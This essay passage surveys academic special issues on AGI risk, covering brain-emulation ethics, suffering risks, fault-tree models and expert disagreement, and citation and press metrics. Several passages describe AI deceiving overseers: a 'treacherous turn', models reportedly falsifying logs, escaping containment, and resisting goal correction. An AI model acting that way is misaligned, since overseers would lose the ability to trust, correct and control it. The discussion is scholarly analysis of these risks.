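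Sandberg's argument needs only a reasonable chance that simulations can suffer. Someone who is 95% sure that they feel nothing should still expect, on average, 50,000 victims if experimenters torment a million emulated mice. A sceptic could reasonably ignore that harm only if almost certain that simulations feel nothing, and philosophers disagree too much about consciousness to justify such certainty.

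Sandberg hoped to learn more by building a human emulation and asking whether it felt conscious or was in pain. If it said yes, that would reveal little, because a faithful copy of a person would give that person's answer whether or not it felt anything. It would be more surprising if the emulation said no, but that might only mean the copy was faulty.

### Emulated people

Anyone who volunteered for emulation would take an enormous risk, since scanning would most likely destroy the original brain. Sandberg compared volunteering to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of "success". Although experimenters should treat an emulation as though it might have feelings as a precaution, a cautious volunteer would remember that it might have none, in which case the volunteer would die.

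Early emulations might also be brain-damaged. Sandberg wrote that if it is wrong to switch off a living patient in the same condition, it is wrong to switch off the emulation. Developers could end up looking after many emulated "patients" at great expense, with no realistic hope of a cure. The problem is still open, and Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues in its 2025 roadmap. If developers built 1,000 candidates and kept the best, they would have to decide what to do with the other 999 possible minds. Pausing them seems better than deleting them, since a paused emulation doesn't suffer and somebody may learn how to repair it, but the pause could last forever.

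Copying emulations would disrupt the law. Sandberg asked whether a contract or a marriage would bind every copy, and whether every copy would be guilty of the original's crimes. A candidate losing an election by 490 votes to 510 would win if one supporter made 21 copies of himself, unless the copies had to share a vote. An emulation that restarted from that morning's backup would lose a day of memories, which is much less bad than dying, and Sandberg left open whether it could therefore volunteer for a lethal experiment. Speed would also cause problems, because a person's one-second pause would seem to last more than eleven days to an emulation running a million times faster than a brain.

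Anyone with access to the computer running an emulated person could erase, alter or secretly copy that person. Sandberg proposed strict privacy rules, tamper-resistant hardware, and legal protection or ownership of the machine an emulation runs on, since the machine is in a sense its body. Chomanski objects that the officials enforcing such laws would be no more trustworthy than the people who make emulations. He suggests that emulations could earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them. But an owner who controls an emulation's hardware could cut it off from every agency, so Chomanski's market would first need something like Sandberg's laws. Emulated animals could not sign contracts, so Chomanski suggests letting people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

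Both proposals depend on secure computers. In a separate paper in JAGI on the dangers of brain emulation, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favoured developing the technology openly, but warned that openness might increase the danger if computers cannot be made secure.

### The 2012 issue on mind uploading

A larger group of writers had already discussed uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. In June 2012, Ben Goertzel and Matthew Iklé edited the *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* of the International Journal of Machine Consciousness, which contains 17 papers. The first six deal mostly with technology, such as electron microscopes for mapping a brain's circuits and tiny robots that would monitor a living brain from inside.

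Many of the others are about what would survive the transfer. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, my Mind, and I*, questions the philosophical assumptions behind the hope of "digital immortality", and another paper, according to its title, explains why uploading will not work. Choe, Kwon and Chung (2012), in *Time, Consciousness, and Mind Uploading*, consider how consciousness relates to time. Only one title, "Seeking Normative Guidelines for Novel Future Forms of Consciousness", is plainly about ethics, and none mentions animals. Sandberg's concern for laboratory mice was therefore unusual, although experiments on mice would raise ethical problems long before anybody could upload a person.

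### AI systems that copy no brain

Sandberg's rule depends on having an original to compare, so it gives no guidance on language models, which are not copies of any animal. Sebo and Long (2023) argue more generally, in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, that people owe moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. This is close to Sandberg's reasoning, but writers on animals reason in the same way, so the similarity doesn't show that Sebo and Long took it from him. His influence on later work about emulations is clearer, since Chomanski credits him with pioneering the ethics of emulation.

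Following the general argument could require very large sacrifices. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, accepts that people should give at least some consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some AIs. If each of a quintillion beings counted for a billionth as much as a person, together they would count as much as a billion people. Sandberg's rule avoids much of this sacrifice because it covers only emulations and gives each one no more consideration than the corresponding animal gets.

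Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong examine the problem in a 2025 review essay, *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. They stress that people don't know which things are conscious or what follows morally if they are, and that each uncertainty affects the other. For example, if everything is conscious but some things have no moral status, then consciousness isn't enough to give a being moral status. Given these uncertainties, nobody can defend a figure like one billionth. Precautions that require little sacrifice are still reasonable, but large human sacrifices are much harder to justify.

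*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, a forum post, tries to reason from emulations to language models. It argues that emulations would clearly deserve moral consideration because of their computations, and that language models contain representations of emotion whose structure matches human feelings. The post treats this match as necessary for moral consideration, not as proof. Even so, the match is weak evidence, because a model that learns to predict human writing needs to represent how emotions relate to one another, whether or not it has emotions itself.

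Müller's doubt that anything can have goals without feeling pleasure and pain is also relevant to which AI systems deserve consideration. He repeated it in his 2016 editorial, but no longer added that people would have duties towards an AI with goals. He treated feeling pleasure and pain as the same thing as having experiences. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whom Qureshi and Wiblin quote, distinguishes the two. He suggests that an AI might have sophisticated agency but no experiences, or have experiences that never feel good or bad.

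The answer to Müller depends partly on what "goal" means. A chess program pursues victory in the sense that matters to its opponent, and it doesn't need feelings to do so. Whether victory matters to the program is a different question. Even if it doesn't, that would not have settled for Sandberg how to treat the program, because he was not sure that a being needs experience to deserve moral consideration.

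If some AI systems deserve consideration, the safety measures in the rest of the JETAI issue become harder to defend. Adam Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that avoiding both building dangerous AI and mistreating AI that matters morally would be extremely hard. Confining such a system could amount to imprisonment, and io9's list of rights for conscious software includes a right not to have its source code altered without its consent, which would rule out correcting its goals. Bradley and Saad say that the obvious solution is not to create such systems, but that this may be unrealistic. Designers could instead try to make systems that don't mind correction, much as Sandberg would leave out a mouse's pain signals. But designing artificial beings to be reliable servants may exploit them, a worry Chomanski mentions.

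## Which special issues followed, and what did they add?

In 2014, anyone who wanted to know what people proposed to do about AGI had to search through conference volumes, blogs, a project wiki and essays on personal websites. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, collected the proposals in a 33-page survey for the physics journal Physica Scripta. It was a single article, not a special issue, but it became the map that later authors worked from. It sorts the proposals into three classes:

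- **Societal proposals** concern what people should do. They include doing nothing, fitting AGIs into existing law and markets, regulating research, merging with machines and giving up AGI research altogether.
- **External constraints** limit what an AGI can do, for example by confining it.
- **Internal design** aims to make the AGI itself safe, for example by having it learn human values or only answer questions.

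Most of the proposals in the JETAI issue, including GOLEM, concern an AGI's internal design, while Yampolskiy and Fox's review boards are a societal measure. For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, merging with machines, confinement, question-answering systems and deliberate weaknesses in an AGI's motivation. For the long term, they preferred value learning and human-like architectures.

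Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that law and trade could protect people unless the machines were designed to be safe. Hanson had hoped that machines would find it worthwhile to keep agreements with humans. In reply, Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed to Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because engines had pushed the value of a horse's work below the price of its feed. Laws could forbid machines to treat people this way, they argued, but only other powerful machines could enforce those laws, and the enforcers would already have to be safe.

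Safe designs are not enough if some developers don't use them. If nine out of ten projects are perfectly safe and the tenth has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is still 20%. Sotala and Yampolskiy said this point is often forgotten, and it became more prominent in the later issues.

They also warned that slow progress can be misleading. Suppose a project needs 100 months of human work. If machines do half of it almost instantly, the project takes 50 months, which is only twice as fast. If they do 99% of it, the project takes one month. Going from half to 99% therefore makes development 50 times faster. (Sotala and Yampolskiy give 99 times, which is too high.)

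### The Informatica issue

Yampolskiy edited the 2017 issue with Nell Watson, an engineer and futurist; Matthijs Maas, who was writing a doctorate in law; and Ryan Carey, a research intern in AI safety. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction*, the four argued that planning for superintelligence cuts across so many disciplines that the most important work often has "no natural home" in any of them. The contents page for Informatica's *Vol. 41 No. 4* (2017) illustrates the difficulty, listing the seven papers on superintelligence alongside ordinary ones on watermarking images and teaching programming by phone.

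The guest editors put four of the seven papers in a group about the strategic landscape. Two of these, discussed below, are about extreme suffering and expert disagreement. In the third, Mikhail Batin and colleagues survey how AI could help people live longer, perhaps until medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy every year. In the fourth, David Jilk argues that an AI could sustain an intelligence explosion only if it had a humanlike faculty for concepts and language.

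The other three papers recommend particular research. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay wrote two of them. In one, they propose studying the values that humans share with other mammals, so that a machine with this background knowledge could infer a person's values from fewer examples. In the other, they treat computer algebra programs as primitive question-answering AIs and look for lessons about provable safety in attempts to connect these programs to theorem provers. Daniel Eth wanted faster development of tiny probes for recording brain activity, because they would make it more likely that the first AGI is a brain emulation. His recommendation depends on emulations being safer than other kinds of AI, which Chalmers also believed.

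Gams was less convinced of the risks of AGI than his guest editors were. His *Editor-in-Chief's Introduction* called the Turing test a "mission impossible" for even the most advanced systems, and suggested that people may not need to worry much about machines that surpass them in every category. He still thought AI's power was dangerous because people could misuse it, but he also thought humanity needed rapid progress in AI to avoid destroying itself.

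### Fates worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that some futures would be worse than human extinction, which most earlier papers on risk had treated as the worst possible outcome. They defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They compared this to how individuals judge their own lives, citing a survey in which most severely ill hospital patients said that being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube, would be worse than death.

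Sotala and Gloor distinguished three outcomes. The examples use illustrative numbers:

| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | A fraction of a huge population suffers terribly, and this alone exceeds all past suffering | 0.1% of 10²⁰ people suffer terribly, which is 10¹⁷ people |
| Net suffering | At some time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones | 6 billion unhappy, 4 billion happy |
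| Pan-generational net suffering | The same is true of everyone who will ever live | Every generation is like the one above |

If the generation with 6 billion unhappy people is followed by one with 1 billion unhappy and 9 billion happy people, the totals are 7 billion unhappy and 13 billion happy people. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept the bad generation for the sake of the good one. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject it if it included torture. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommended looking for work that reduces one of the two risks, extinction or extreme suffering, without increasing the other, since people with either view could support it.

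Economic competition might fill the future with miserable but productive minds, and better technology would give sadists more power over their victims. A superintelligence in control of the world could prevent both, but it could also cause suffering itself. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour effectively, so a machine indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of workers that feel pain. It might also run detailed simulations of people to study their psychology and then delete them.

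Even a machine with fairly good values could cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, which comes to about 3 × 10²¹ a year. A utilitarian machine that accepted this estimate might build robots that suffer rather than spend another year designing painless ones.

The strongest objection Sotala and Gloor discuss is that people cause suffering mostly because doing so is convenient. Farmers use factory farming because it is efficient, and would have little reason to continue if laboratory-grown meat became cheaper. Sotala and Gloor reply that the efficient option won't always be the kind one, which is true but shows only that the danger is possible. They make a much stronger case that s-risks would be severe than that they are probable. They claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but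 support this mainly by describing ways extreme suffering could come about. Some of these depend on whether quite simple programs can suffer, which nobody knows.

### Fault trees

JETAI had also returned to the subject in 2017, and it later published a systematic review of AGI risks by McLean and colleagues. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) used fault trees, which engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. A fault tree has the disaster at the top and, below it, the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate requires all the events under it to happen, while an OR gate needs only one. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each event does *not* happen and subtracts the result from 1.

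Here is a small tree with illustrative numbers:

| Event | What it takes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gains control | It improves itself rapidly (0.5) AND escapes containment (0.4) | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Its goals are unsafe | The designers' theory is wrong (0.3) OR they make a coding error (0.2) OR somebody sabotages the system (0.1) | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | The AI gains control AND its goals are unsafe | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

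The tree can help people choose between precautions. Halving the chance of escape reduces the risk from about 10% to 5%. Eliminating every error of theory reduces it only to 5.6%, because coding errors and sabotage remain.

Barrett and Baum's full model requires six conditions for a catastrophe:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. Somebody builds an AI that does so.
3. Containment fails.
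4. People fail to make its goals safe.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

They then added precautions, drawn largely from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, and showed which branches each would affect. They assigned no probabilities, because they considered many of them too uncertain.

The choice of gates can matter as much as the probabilities. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the later containment measures fail, but then say that both must fail. An OR gate would raise the risk in the small tree from 10% to 35%. The AND gate makes more sense, since an AI that never improves itself can't become a superintelligence that needs containing. Elsewhere they deliberately leave the gate undecided, because nobody knows whether safety measures taken before the AI starts improving itself could replace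 measures taken during the process, or whether both are necessary.

### Bostrom against Goertzel

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, put numbers on three of the six conditions for the Informatica issue. They wanted to know how much it matters whether Bostrom or Ben Goertzel is right. The probabilities are their own reading of each man's arguments:

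| Question | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will containment fail? | 0.6, because a weak AI will hide its real values until it is too strong to stop (a "treacherous turn") | 0.5, because it will reveal bad values before it learns to deceive (a "sordid stumble") | 0.1 |
| Will people fail to give it safe goals? | 0.9, because human values are very hard to convey | 0.4, because they are only somewhat harder to learn than other concepts | 0.3 |
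| Will it fail to make its own goals safe? | 0.95, because it will protect the goals it has | 0.5, because superintelligent minds may converge on similar values | 0.9 |

Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience. Bostrom's probability of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 51%, and Goertzel's is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. They combined the two views by averaging the answers to each question, using weights they chose themselves. The average for containment is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. The other two averages are 0.55 and 0.905, and multiplying all three gives a combined probability of about 25%.

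They warned that their estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and that 25% was probably too high, because it assumes that somebody is certain to build such an AI. If the chance of that were 20%, the 25% would fall to 5%. The estimates are more useful for showing where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. Bostrom's probability is 1.2 times Goertzel's on containment, 1.9 times on whether the AI will correct its own goals, and 2.25 times on whether people can give it safe goals. On these estimates, research on how hard it is to teach human values would do most to settle the dispute.

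The method also treats each question separately. With equal weights it gives 26%, while averaging the two men's final answers gives about 31%. Averaging the final answers is better if the disagreements have a common cause, such as different views of what minds are like, because whoever is right on one question is then probably right on the others.

Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn little weight partly because the AIs of 2017 were far from able to outwit people with elaborate lies. Later evidence partly supports them. Researchers caught late versions of OpenAI's o3 falsifying logs, which looks more like a sordid stumble than a successful deception. But people can only count the deceptions they discover, so such evidence will always favour the sordid stumble.

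They also used the model to study confinement. A strictly confined AI is less likely to escape, but it may learn less about human values. For example, confinement that lowers the chance of escape from 0.51 to 0.41 reduces the overall risk only if the chance of unsafe goals, previously 0.55, stays below about 0.68. Bostrom had favoured a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated. Goertzel thought that an AI in contact with many people would be less likely to go astray. Developers of language models have mostly followed Goertzel's approach, though probably for commercial reasons.

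The group of contributors was still small. Baum and colleagues thanked five authors from the 2014 JETAI issue, including Goertzel, for comments on their paper. They also thanked three of the four guest editors, Carey, Maas and Watson, for comments, and the fourth, Yampolskiy, was a co-author.

### From designing agents to coordinating people

Yampolskiy and Allison Duettmann devoted the Big Data and Cognitive Computing collection to how the people and governments building AI could cooperate, a question that most of the 2014 papers had passed over. They gave three reasons for this choice. Agreements could give researchers time to solve the technical problems, because rivals would not have to cut corners on safety. Coordination was also a familiar problem, with historical precedents and known participants. And it was urgent, because major powers seemed to be starting a race. They invited papers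 on many topics, including races, openness in research, surveillance and the regulation of AI.

This change of subject follows from Sotala and Yampolskiy's point about unsafe projects. Omohundro's proofs, for instance, would not protect anyone from a developer who skipped them to finish first. The Informatica issue had already begun to shift, with four of its seven papers on strategy. But guest editors choose their themes, so the sequence of issues exaggerates the change in the field. The Informatica editors noted that technical AI safety was becoming a separate field, and some of that work could now fit within computer science.

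The journal Information published a more sceptical special issue, which Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted as the book *AI and the Singularity*. In their lead paper, "The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes", Robert Logan, a physicist, and Adriana Braga, a communications scholar, argued that computers will never be smarter than their creators because human intelligence also involves curiosity, intuition, emotion, purpose and humour. They then invited others to support or attack the paper, much as the Journal of Consciousness Studies had done with Chalmers's paper. Contributors included the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who wrote on the "barrier of meaning", and Yampolskiy, who argued that the singularity may be near. Baum wrote two papers, one on how people could use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool.

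In their editorial, Logan and Braga describe how software nearly missed the collision of two neutron stars. One detector registered a gravitational wave, but the program at another rejected the signal because of a glitch, and a scientist found it only by checking the data himself. They conclude that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence. The story is a good reason to check a program's output, but one program's mistake doesn't establish a limit on all later programs. Human qualities such as humour also matter to their argument only if a machine needs them to outperform people, and a machine could be dangerous without a sense of humour.

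### Philosophy journals since 2024

Yampolskiy continued to edit special issues. One of them, *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence* for the journal Philosophies, closed to submissions in 2021 and still listed wireheading and off-switches among its topics. The largest recent issue, the 2025 AI safety issue of Philosophical Studies, came from academic philosophers. Digitale Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library's catalogue, lists 22 papers in it, compared with nine in the JETAI issue.

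The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced the call for papers in June 2023. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, edited the issue with Cameron Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher who, according to Rutgers University, held a fellowship at the centre that year. Several of the authors had also been fellows there. The issue therefore grew out of a safety organisation, just as the JETAI issue grew out of FHI. The main difference is that far more of the CAIS issue's authors were professional philosophers, whereas many of the 2014 authors were computer scientists or independent researchers.

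Many of the papers return to the premises of the older literature. David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, and Adam Bales asks whether an AGI would avoid exploitation by maximising expected utility, as Omohundro claimed in 2008. J. Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin re-examine instrumental convergence. Three papers are about switching an AI off, including one about an AI that *wants* to be shut down. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D’Alessandro (2024) considers whether moral rules that forbid certain acts would make a machine safe, a question close to Brundage's.

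Other papers discuss systems that did not exist in 2014. One examines attempts to build a lie detector for language models. Christian Tarsney writes about deception by these models, and in his abstract on PhilArchive he begins by observing that they have human-level linguistic abilities in many contexts. Eight years earlier, Gams had thought the Turing test was out of reach.

Some authors also argued for a broader view of the danger. Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field should include every effort to prevent harm from AI and judge each on its merits. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive takeover with an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event makes it collapse. Barrett and Baum's fault tree leaves out the accumulative kind because every path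 through it requires a superintelligence to gain control. If Kasirzadeh is right, a very low probability of catastrophe in their tree would not show that humanity is safe from AI.

More issues were planned for 2026. *July Edition*, a newsletter on the philosophy of computing, advertised a Philosophical Studies issue on superintelligent robots. According to UPF's *Call for Papers Special Issue Journal of Ethics* (2025), Catia Faria and Yip Fai Tse wanted papers on how AI should treat animals, whereas Sandberg had asked how people should treat emulated animals. ISPR's *Call* (2026) invited papers by 31 May for an issue of AI and Ethics on agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. One of the issue's guest editors worked at Google Research.

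The new journal Philosophy of AI opened its first volume with an article on existential risk, followed by critics' comments and the authors' replies. The article, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), reverses the usual question by asking how humanity could survive, and identifies four main ways. Technical obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

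Humanity dies out only if all four fail, so this is a fault tree with one AND gate. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the risk is about 6%. But the failures may not be independent, because the commercial pressure that defeats a ban could also lead companies to neglect their systems' goals and the means of disabling them. If those three always failed together, the risk would be 25%.

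## How much were these papers read and cited, and why?

By 9 June 2015, a little over a year after the JETAI issue appeared, the publisher's website had recorded 21,356 views of the issue's nine papers. Omohundro's paper accounted for 17,559 of those views (82%), and Ben Goertzel's for 52. These figures come from the journal's contents page, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*. The page also gives each paper's citations in Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit their reference lists, and a score from Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions in news and social media.

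| Paper | Views | Crossref citations | Altmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | 17,559 | 2 | 148 |
| Sandberg | 2,020 | 1 | 77 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 702 | 1 | 4 |
| Brundage | 526 | 1 | 7 |
| Ted Goertzel | 194 | 1 | 5 |
| Yampolskiy | 144 | 1 | none shown |
| Potapov and Rodionov | 97 | 1 | none shown |
| Kornai | 62 | 2 | none shown |
| Ben Goertzel | 52 | 1 | none shown |

A view means somebody downloaded the PDF or opened the full text on the publisher's site, so one reader could count twice, and anybody who read a free copy elsewhere was not counted. The nine papers averaged 2,373 views, but the median paper, Ted Goertzel's, had only 194. Müller's editorial had 1,075, more views than seven of the nine papers it introduced.

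In his 2016 editorial, Müller reports about 20,000 downloads in the first year, which fits the publisher's total, and says that three of JETAI's five most downloaded papers came from the issue. A paper did not need many views to reach the top five, however. Only two of the issue's papers had passed 2,000 views by June 2015, so the third was probably either the editorial, with about 1,100, or the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, with about 700.

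The nine papers have 11 Crossref citations in total, nine of which probably come from Müller's editorial. Every paper has at least one citation, which would be the case if the editorial cited each of them once. The other two would be one citation of Omohundro's paper and one of Kornai's. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* lists the editorial among the works that cite a different article, so Crossref does count citations from it. Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of academic literature, show the same counts for all nine papers, so a gap in Crossref's coverage probably doesn't explain the low numbers.

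Two citations in 14 months is very few, but JETAI papers did not usually get many. The journal's impact factor for 2013 was 0.527, which means its articles from 2011 and 2012 received about half a citation each, on average, during 2013. At that rate, nine articles would receive fewer than five citations in a year. New papers usually get fewer still, because papers that cite them take time to write and publish. More views made no visible difference to citations at this stage, as Omohundro's paper had 283 times as many views as Kornai's and each had two citations.

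### The chess robot in the news

Taylor & Francis promoted Omohundro's paper with a press release in April 2014. The version for news organisations, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, warns readers that a computer they beat at chess could be a very sore loser, and compares the danger to the plot of a *Terminator* film. It then lists four of Omohundro's drives as kinds of harmful behaviour, and mentions his proposal for a sequence of provably safe systems only in the last paragraph. The release links to the full paper, which the publisher had made free to read.

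The press covered it within days. Business Standard (2014), an Indian newspaper, published a story on 17 April that ends with the release's pun about keeping chess robots "in check". The story attributes Omohundro's words to "researchers", although he was the paper's only author, which suggests the writer worked from the release rather than the paper.

Ten days later, *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (Omohundro, 2014) listed 17 articles in five languages. Omohundro noted that most concentrated on the dangers of uncontrolled AI, though some also discussed how to develop it safely. One article, from the magazine Reason, is dated 31 March, ten days before the paper went online, so the release can't explain all the interest.

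According to Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, the paper was downloaded 10,000 times in the first week and is the most downloaded in JETAI's history. If the figure is right, more than half of the views up to June 2015 came in that week, and the remaining 7,500 or so came at about 125 a week.

On 27 May 2014 Taylor & Francis issued a release titled *Can software suffer?* about Sandberg's paper, which also attracted press coverage. The paper became the second most viewed of the nine, and together with Omohundro's it had 92% of the views. The releases didn't necessarily create this readership, because the publisher presumably chose papers that it expected to interest the public, and newspapers are more likely to cover suffering software or murderous chess robots than a meta-architecture for preserving goals.

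The publisher later used the robot again in a comic strip to go with the film *Terminator Genisys*, as Omohundro (2015) describes in *taylor francis comic strip could a chess robot cause judgement day*. A reader replied that Ambrose Bierce had written about a chess-playing robot that kills its inventor more than a century earlier, in "Moxon's Master". The comic strip came out a month after the June 2015 count, so it did not add to the 17,559 views.

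Few people who follow a link from a story about killer chess robots go on to write research papers, which probably explains much of the gap between how often Omohundro's paper was viewed and how often it was cited. That gap doesn't show whether specialists used the special issue. Their reference lists are better evidence of that.

### Which later works cited the papers?

The works compared here are a small, hand-picked sample, so they can show patterns but not how often researchers cited the papers overall. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, is a landmark of the newer research on machine learning. It sets out five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, surveys research on AGI itself, so its bibliography is where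 one would most expect to find the JETAI papers. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), by McLean, Read and colleagues, was published in JETAI and reviews peer-reviewed articles on AGI risk.

The table also includes two papers from 2012 for comparison: Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", which introduced the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, and Hibbard's paper on model-based utility functions.

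| Work | Confirmed citations | Confirmed omissions |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* | Armstrong and colleagues, Brundage, Bostrom 2012 |
| *AGI Safety Literature Review* | Brundage, Hibbard 2012, Bostrom 2012, *Superintelligence* | Omohundro, Ted Goertzel, Ben Goertzel, Potapov and Rodionov, Kornai |
| McLean and colleagues | Brundage, *Superintelligence* | The other eight JETAI papers, Hibbard 2012, Bostrom 2012 |

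Brundage's paper did best, although it was only the fourth most viewed. Omohundro's had 33 times as many views but is missing from both reviews of AGI risk. Two specialists, Barrett and Baum, cited both papers in their 2017 fault-tree paper in JETAI, but none of the other seven.

Bostrom's 2012 paper has a much higher reputation than anything in the JETAI issue, but only one of the three works in the table cites it. A missing citation in one of these works is therefore weak evidence that a paper had no influence. Hibbard's record is also mixed, since *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report on the case for worrying about misaligned AI, does not cite his paper.

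Later researchers had not forgotten the JETAI authors. The three bibliographies in the table include other work by at least nine of the twelve:

- Amodei and colleagues cite three other works by Armstrong, on utility indifference, on reducing an AI's impact, and on how agents learn values. They also cite a paper on containing AGI that Yampolskiy co-wrote.
- Everitt and colleagues cite Omohundro's talk from 2007 and his 2008 paper on the basic AI drives. They also cite an expert survey on human-level AI by Seth Baum and both Goertzels, a later report on malicious uses of AI by Brundage and others, and a paper on AI races that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.
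- McLean and colleagues cite a paper that Sandberg co-wrote on AIs that only answer questions, and two that Sotala co-wrote.

The machine learning researchers also had links to this circle. In their acknowledgements, Amodei and colleagues thank Toby Ord, who had helped organise the Oxford conference; Daniel Dewey, who wrote a chapter for the 2016 book; and Laurent Orseau, co-inventor of the delusion box. Their omissions are therefore unlikely to be due to ignorance of the field.

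Everitt and colleagues also show that special issues could reach specialists. They cite five papers from four issues: Hutter's reply to Chalmers from the 2012 Journal of Consciousness Studies, Bostrom from Minds and Machines, Brundage from JETAI, and Eth and Jilk from Informatica. Hutter's is a self-citation, since he co-wrote the review. (The Big Data and Cognitive Computing collection was still in progress.) They also cite a 2017 JETAI paper on the safety of brain-like AGI, so they did not overlook the journal.

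### A systematic review that mostly missed the issue

McLean and colleagues worked mainly in human factors, the study of how people interact with technical systems. They wanted to know how much formal scientific work had come out of concern about AGI. In a systematic review, researchers set their search terms and rules for including articles in advance, so that others can repeat the search.

On 26 August 2020 they searched three databases for phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" or "strong AI" together with words such as "risk" or "safety". This produced 136 results, including 39 duplicates. They rejected 80 of the remaining 97 after reading the titles and abstracts, and six more after reading the full text, which left 11. They then checked 18 promising titles from those articles' bibliographies and accepted five, for a total of 16.

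Brundage's paper is the only one of the nine JETAI papers among the 16 articles that met the review's criteria. The review cites none of the other eight, even though it appeared in the same journal. Three more of the 16 came from special issues: Yampolskiy's 2012 paper on confining AI, from the Journal of Consciousness Studies, and the two Informatica papers on extreme suffering and on the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel. So a quarter of the 16 came from the special issues, a large share for so few issues.

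The selection rules probably explain several of the omissions, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. McLean and colleagues excluded articles that dealt only with the architecture or programming of an AGI, which could rule out GOLEM and perhaps Potapov and Rodionov's learning agent. They also excluded commentaries on different viewpoints and articles only about when human-level AI will arrive. The search terms could miss relevant papers too. The abstract in the 2013 preprint of Omohundro's paper opens by referring to "autonomous systems", not AGI, and Kornai's title uses only the abbreviation.

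Eight of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of model, such as a fault tree, two examined existing laws or risk standards, and one surveyed students in Taiwan. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six groups:

1. An AGI escapes its owners' control.
2. It receives or develops unsafe goals.
3. Developers build an unsafe AGI, for example because they are racing to be first.
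4. It has poor ethics, morals or values.
5. Laws and risk management are inadequate.
6. Humanity faces an existential threat.

These groups mix causes with results, because an AGI with unsafe goals could escape control and threaten humanity's existence. An analyst who treated all three as separate risks could count the same disaster three times.

The more useful criticism is that only three of the articles described what their AGI would do. Most methods of risk assessment begin with a description of the system's tasks and goals. An engineer assessing a machine, for example, would first ask whether it was a lift or a chainsaw. Müller had raised much the same worry about the JETAI issue. Omohundro's chess robot is an exception, because it has a stated goal and specific ways to cause harm.

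McLean and colleagues feared that politicians would not take AGI seriously without more peer-reviewed research. They noted that fewer than a third of the 314 references in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey were peer-reviewed journal articles, and that many of those were not directly about AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents McLean and colleagues' review as one of the frameworks in the repository, a collection of published lists of AI risks. Brundage's paper is one of the articles the review drew on for its list, so it has reached the repository's users indirectly.

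### Did machine learning leave the papers behind?

Amodei and colleagues put FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". They acknowledge that MIRI studied several of the same problems, including wireheading, but at "a more philosophical level" and with little attention to modern machine learning. They wanted problems that researchers could study experimentally.

One of their suggestions was to train a speech recognition system on a standard set of recordings and have it estimate its own reliability on noisy or accented speech. If the system assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 transcriptions, about 80 should be correct. Systems in 2016 were usually overconfident on recordings unlike those they were trained on. A student could begin work on this problem with existing data and software, but testing GOLEM required an AGI, which nobody had.

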